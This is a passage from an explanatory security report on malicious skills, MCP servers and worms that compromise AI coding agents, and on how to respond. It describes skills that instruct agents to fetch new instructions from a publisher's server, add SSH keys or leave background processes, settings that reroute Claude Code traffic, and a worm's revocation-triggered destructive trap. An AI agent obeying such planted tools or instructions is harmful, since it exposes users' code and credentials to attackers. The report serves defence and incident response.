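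Deleting the repository may not be enough, because the security company Tenable found that versions of the worm also search the user's home directory for AI tools' settings and add a hook there. Cleaning only the main branch isn't enough either, since OpenSourceMalware reports that the worm could write its task file to up to fifty branches of each repository.

A changed setting can also do harm without starting any malware. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes two settings files that made Claude Code send its requests to other companies' servers instead of Anthropic's. Whoever ran those servers could read the user's prompts and source code and alter the replies. It is unclear how these files spread, and some users may have installed them deliberately.

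Other skills that VirusTotal examined left scheduled jobs or new ways into the machine. The wake-up skill instructed the agent to process a file every four hours and check the publisher's server for new instructions. The evilweather skill displayed a weather report while adding its publisher's SSH key to those allowed to log in. The key would work only if the machine accepted SSH connections and the attacker could reach it. A Polymarket skill started a background process that could keep running after the agent had exited.

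A stolen token can keep working after a complete rebuild. Florescu (2026), in *Miasma worm, Part 2*, describes reinstalling everything on two computers in mid-May. On 3 June an attacker used a GitHub token created in January to add malware to five of Florescu's repositories. Wiping the computers had deleted the local copies of the token, but GitHub still accepted it. As in the Mittwald breach, two-factor authentication didn't protect against a stolen token.

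Copies of the malware can also remain after the original is deleted. GitHub can keep a deleted change reachable through forks, so Florescu asked its support staff to purge the malicious ones. When the worm's source code appeared on GitHub in May, several people forked it before it disappeared, according to Datadog Security Labs. The TrojanPony campaign left 413 forks of its skills. Attackers may also publish the same tool in several places. OWASP cites attackers who put malicious skills on both ClawHub and skills.sh, which didn't share scanning results with each other.

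### The order of work

After the August worm stole a GitHub token, revoking the token could trigger a command supplied by the attacker. The worm installed a background program that tested the token every minute and ran the command if GitHub rejected it. Microsoft describes the command as destructive. Marinho says the attacker could change it remotely, so nobody could know in advance what it would do. Most people's first reaction to a stolen token is to revoke it, and Marinho writes that this was right in almost every earlier supply-chain incident.

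For the laptop with the formatter, a safe order would be:

1. Disconnect the laptop from the network but leave it switched on. This stops it from sending out more data, and the worm's trap can't receive a rejection from GitHub while the laptop is offline. Switching it off would destroy evidence in its memory.
2. Copy the logs, the agent's session records and the malicious files to separate storage, without running any of them. The August worm's monitoring program deleted itself after 24 hours, along with a file that recorded when it had started.
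3. Rebuild the laptop if malicious code ran. Removing every known malicious file isn't enough, because the code may have changed something that nobody has discovered. If the tool was only text and reliable logs show that the agent never acted on it, removing the text may be enough.
4. Revoke and replace the credentials from a clean device. The developer must revoke the GitHub token, remove the old SSH key from the company's servers and end every browser session. Malware on the old system could steal the replacements too. In the worm's case, Marinho puts npm tokens first because the worm used them to infect more packages.
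5. Inspect memory files, hooks, editor tasks, scheduled jobs and MCP configuration before restoring them from a backup. Otherwise the developer could reinfect the rebuilt laptop.
6. Check what the attacker did with the stolen credentials, including new package versions, changes to repositories and activity in cloud accounts.

Waiting for a rebuild gives the attacker more time to use the credentials from another computer. According to Marinho, the trap needs a response from GitHub, so once every infected machine is offline, it should be safe to revoke the tokens from a clean device before the rebuild finishes. Revoking them is still dangerous if an infected machine hasn't been found. GitHub can also revoke tokens itself, according to its *Token expiration and revocation*, and this could trigger the trap on a machine whose owner doesn't know it is infected.

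Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how one company looked for such machines during an earlier outbreak by scanning all its computers centrally instead of asking engineers to check their own. If the scan had found an infected machine, the company planned to isolate it and copy its disk before replacing any credentials.

OWASP's short checklist for malicious skills includes isolating the affected agents, revoking credentials, looking for further spread and notifying the registry. It has no step for preserving evidence or rebuilding the machine, so a company that relied on it alone could destroy evidence or miss a hidden change.

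Attackers can make the last check difficult. Florescu first found malicious changes that appeared to come from GitHub's automation bot. Later he found others on side branches, under his own name, with messages such as "Update deps" and dates going back to 2023. Looking for an unfamiliar author or a recent date would have missed these, so he had to search every branch for the malware's file.

Comparing each published package version with its source repository can help find malicious releases. Microsoft found that many of the worm's releases had no matching change in the source. A version with valid provenance can still be malicious, because this worm, like the one that hit TanStack, could publish through a victim's own release process. Users of a malicious release need to be warned and to clean up their own systems, since the infection can return through them, as it did in the Mandiant intrusion.

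### What a registry can do

A registry can remove a malicious tool, publish an advisory about it and notify the people who installed it. With the agent maker's help, it could also block copies already on users' machines. Registries usually remove the tool, but they differ in what they do for people who already have it:

| Registry | Stopping new installations | Helping people who already have the tool |
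|---|---|---|
| npm | Removes malicious versions | Publishes advisories that the `npm audit` command checks against a project's packages |
| PyPI | Can quarantine a project while staff investigate | Public databases list malicious packages, and separate scanners check for them |
| ClawHub | Hides, blocks or deletes listings and can ban accounts | Its moderation policy describes emails to publishers but no notice to installers |
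| Claude Code marketplaces | The marketplace's owner removes the entry | The owner can mark the plugin as removed for existing users |

When npm or PyPI removes a package from its registry, the copies on users' machines remain. Even fast removal can be too late, as it was for the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's package before PyPI removed it. `npm audit` misses MCP servers that agents start with npx.

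ClawHub offers less help after a skill is installed. When Unit 42 reported the five malicious skills it had found, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts, but deleting a listing doesn't clean an agent that has already loaded the skill. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells people to report flaws in someone else's skill to its publisher, and ClawHub doesn't maintain or patch that code. ClawHub's *Security* limits the registry's own advisories to flaws in ClawHub. It promises public disclosure if a platform failure lets malicious content reach users, but doesn't specify whether a malicious skill passing the scanners counts as such a failure.

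According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, a marketplace owner can record a plugin's removal in the catalogue, and recent versions of Claude Code automatically apply the change for existing users. This works only if the owner is honest and acts quickly. Anthropic can itself block impostor marketplaces, because Claude Code checks a marketplace's name at every load and stops loading a third-party marketplace if Anthropic has since reserved its name.

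Agent makers could keep a list of known malicious tools and block them, as browser makers already do with extensions. A mistake in the list could disable a legitimate tool that many people rely on, so publishers would need a quick way to appeal. Blocking a malicious tool wouldn't remove a line it had added to MEMORY.md or revoke a token it had stolen. The user should delete a malicious remote server's address from the agent's configuration and revoke the server's access to other services, since removing the server from a registry does neither.

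### An inventory of installed tools

When researchers report that a tool is malicious, a company needs to know which of its machines have the tool and when they ran it. Software companies answer similar questions with a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and their versions. Agent tools rarely have an equivalent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that developers can add skills to a folder on their own machines without creating any central record.

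OWASP recommends recording each skill's name, version, hash, installation date, installer and latest scan result. That would identify most affected machines, but a skill can change after installation, so the inventory should also keep the hashes and dates of earlier versions. A company could then tell whether a machine had a Paperclip clone before or after it turned malicious on 11 July. A remote server needs a different record because the company has no copy of its program:

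| Question | Skill | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Name, version and hash of the whole folder | Address, operator and hash of its tool definitions |
| Where did it come from? | Registry, repository and publisher's account | Registry entry or the file that added the address |
| Who used it, and when? | Machines, agents, users and dates of each version | Agents, users and dates of connections |
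| What could it reach? | Files, network addresses and tokens available to the agent | Data the agent sent, and the scope of each token it received |
| What else does it rely on? | Linked pages, downloaded programs and other skills | Services behind it, where the operator discloses them |

An inventory shows who was exposed but not what the tool did, so OWASP also recommends logging file access, network connections, shell commands and changes to memory. In the formatter case, these logs could show whether the agent opened the SSH key. The company should store them on another machine, where malware on the laptop can't delete them.

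OWASP rates missing inventories and approval processes as a medium risk, and malicious skills and supply chain compromise as critical. The lower rating makes sense for prevention because an inventory doesn't stop an attack, but a company without one may have to search every computer afterward. OWASP also recommends a formal process for revoking skills when an employee leaves. Otherwise, a skill that nobody maintains could keep running with the former employee's credentials.

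### Who is responsible?

OWASP expects publishers to sign their skills, request few permissions and fix flaws. Registry operators should verify publishers, scan skills and remove malicious ones quickly, while users should check where skills come from and review what they have installed. This division of duties works when an honest publisher makes a mistake, but if the publisher is the attacker, nobody has a clear duty to warn the people who installed the skill.

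The registry may know how many people downloaded a skill but not who they are. The agent maker is often better placed to warn them, because its software loads the skill on each machine. Different companies may run the registry and make the agent, as with Vercel's skills.sh and Anthropic's Claude Code, but OWASP's list doesn't separate the duties of registries from those of agent makers. OWASP recommends that registries share threat information. If agent makers received it too, they could warn users wherever the skill came from.

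Agent makers disagree on how far their responsibility goes. The four vendors affected by Plugin4Shell responded differently, and Anomaly's security policy excludes MCP servers that users configure themselves.

A company can also make cleanup harder by intervening. GitHub's automated systems suspended Florescu's account on 4 June after the attack on his repositories, and GitHub took four days to restore it. During that time the malware stayed in the public repositories, and Florescu couldn't log in to remove it.
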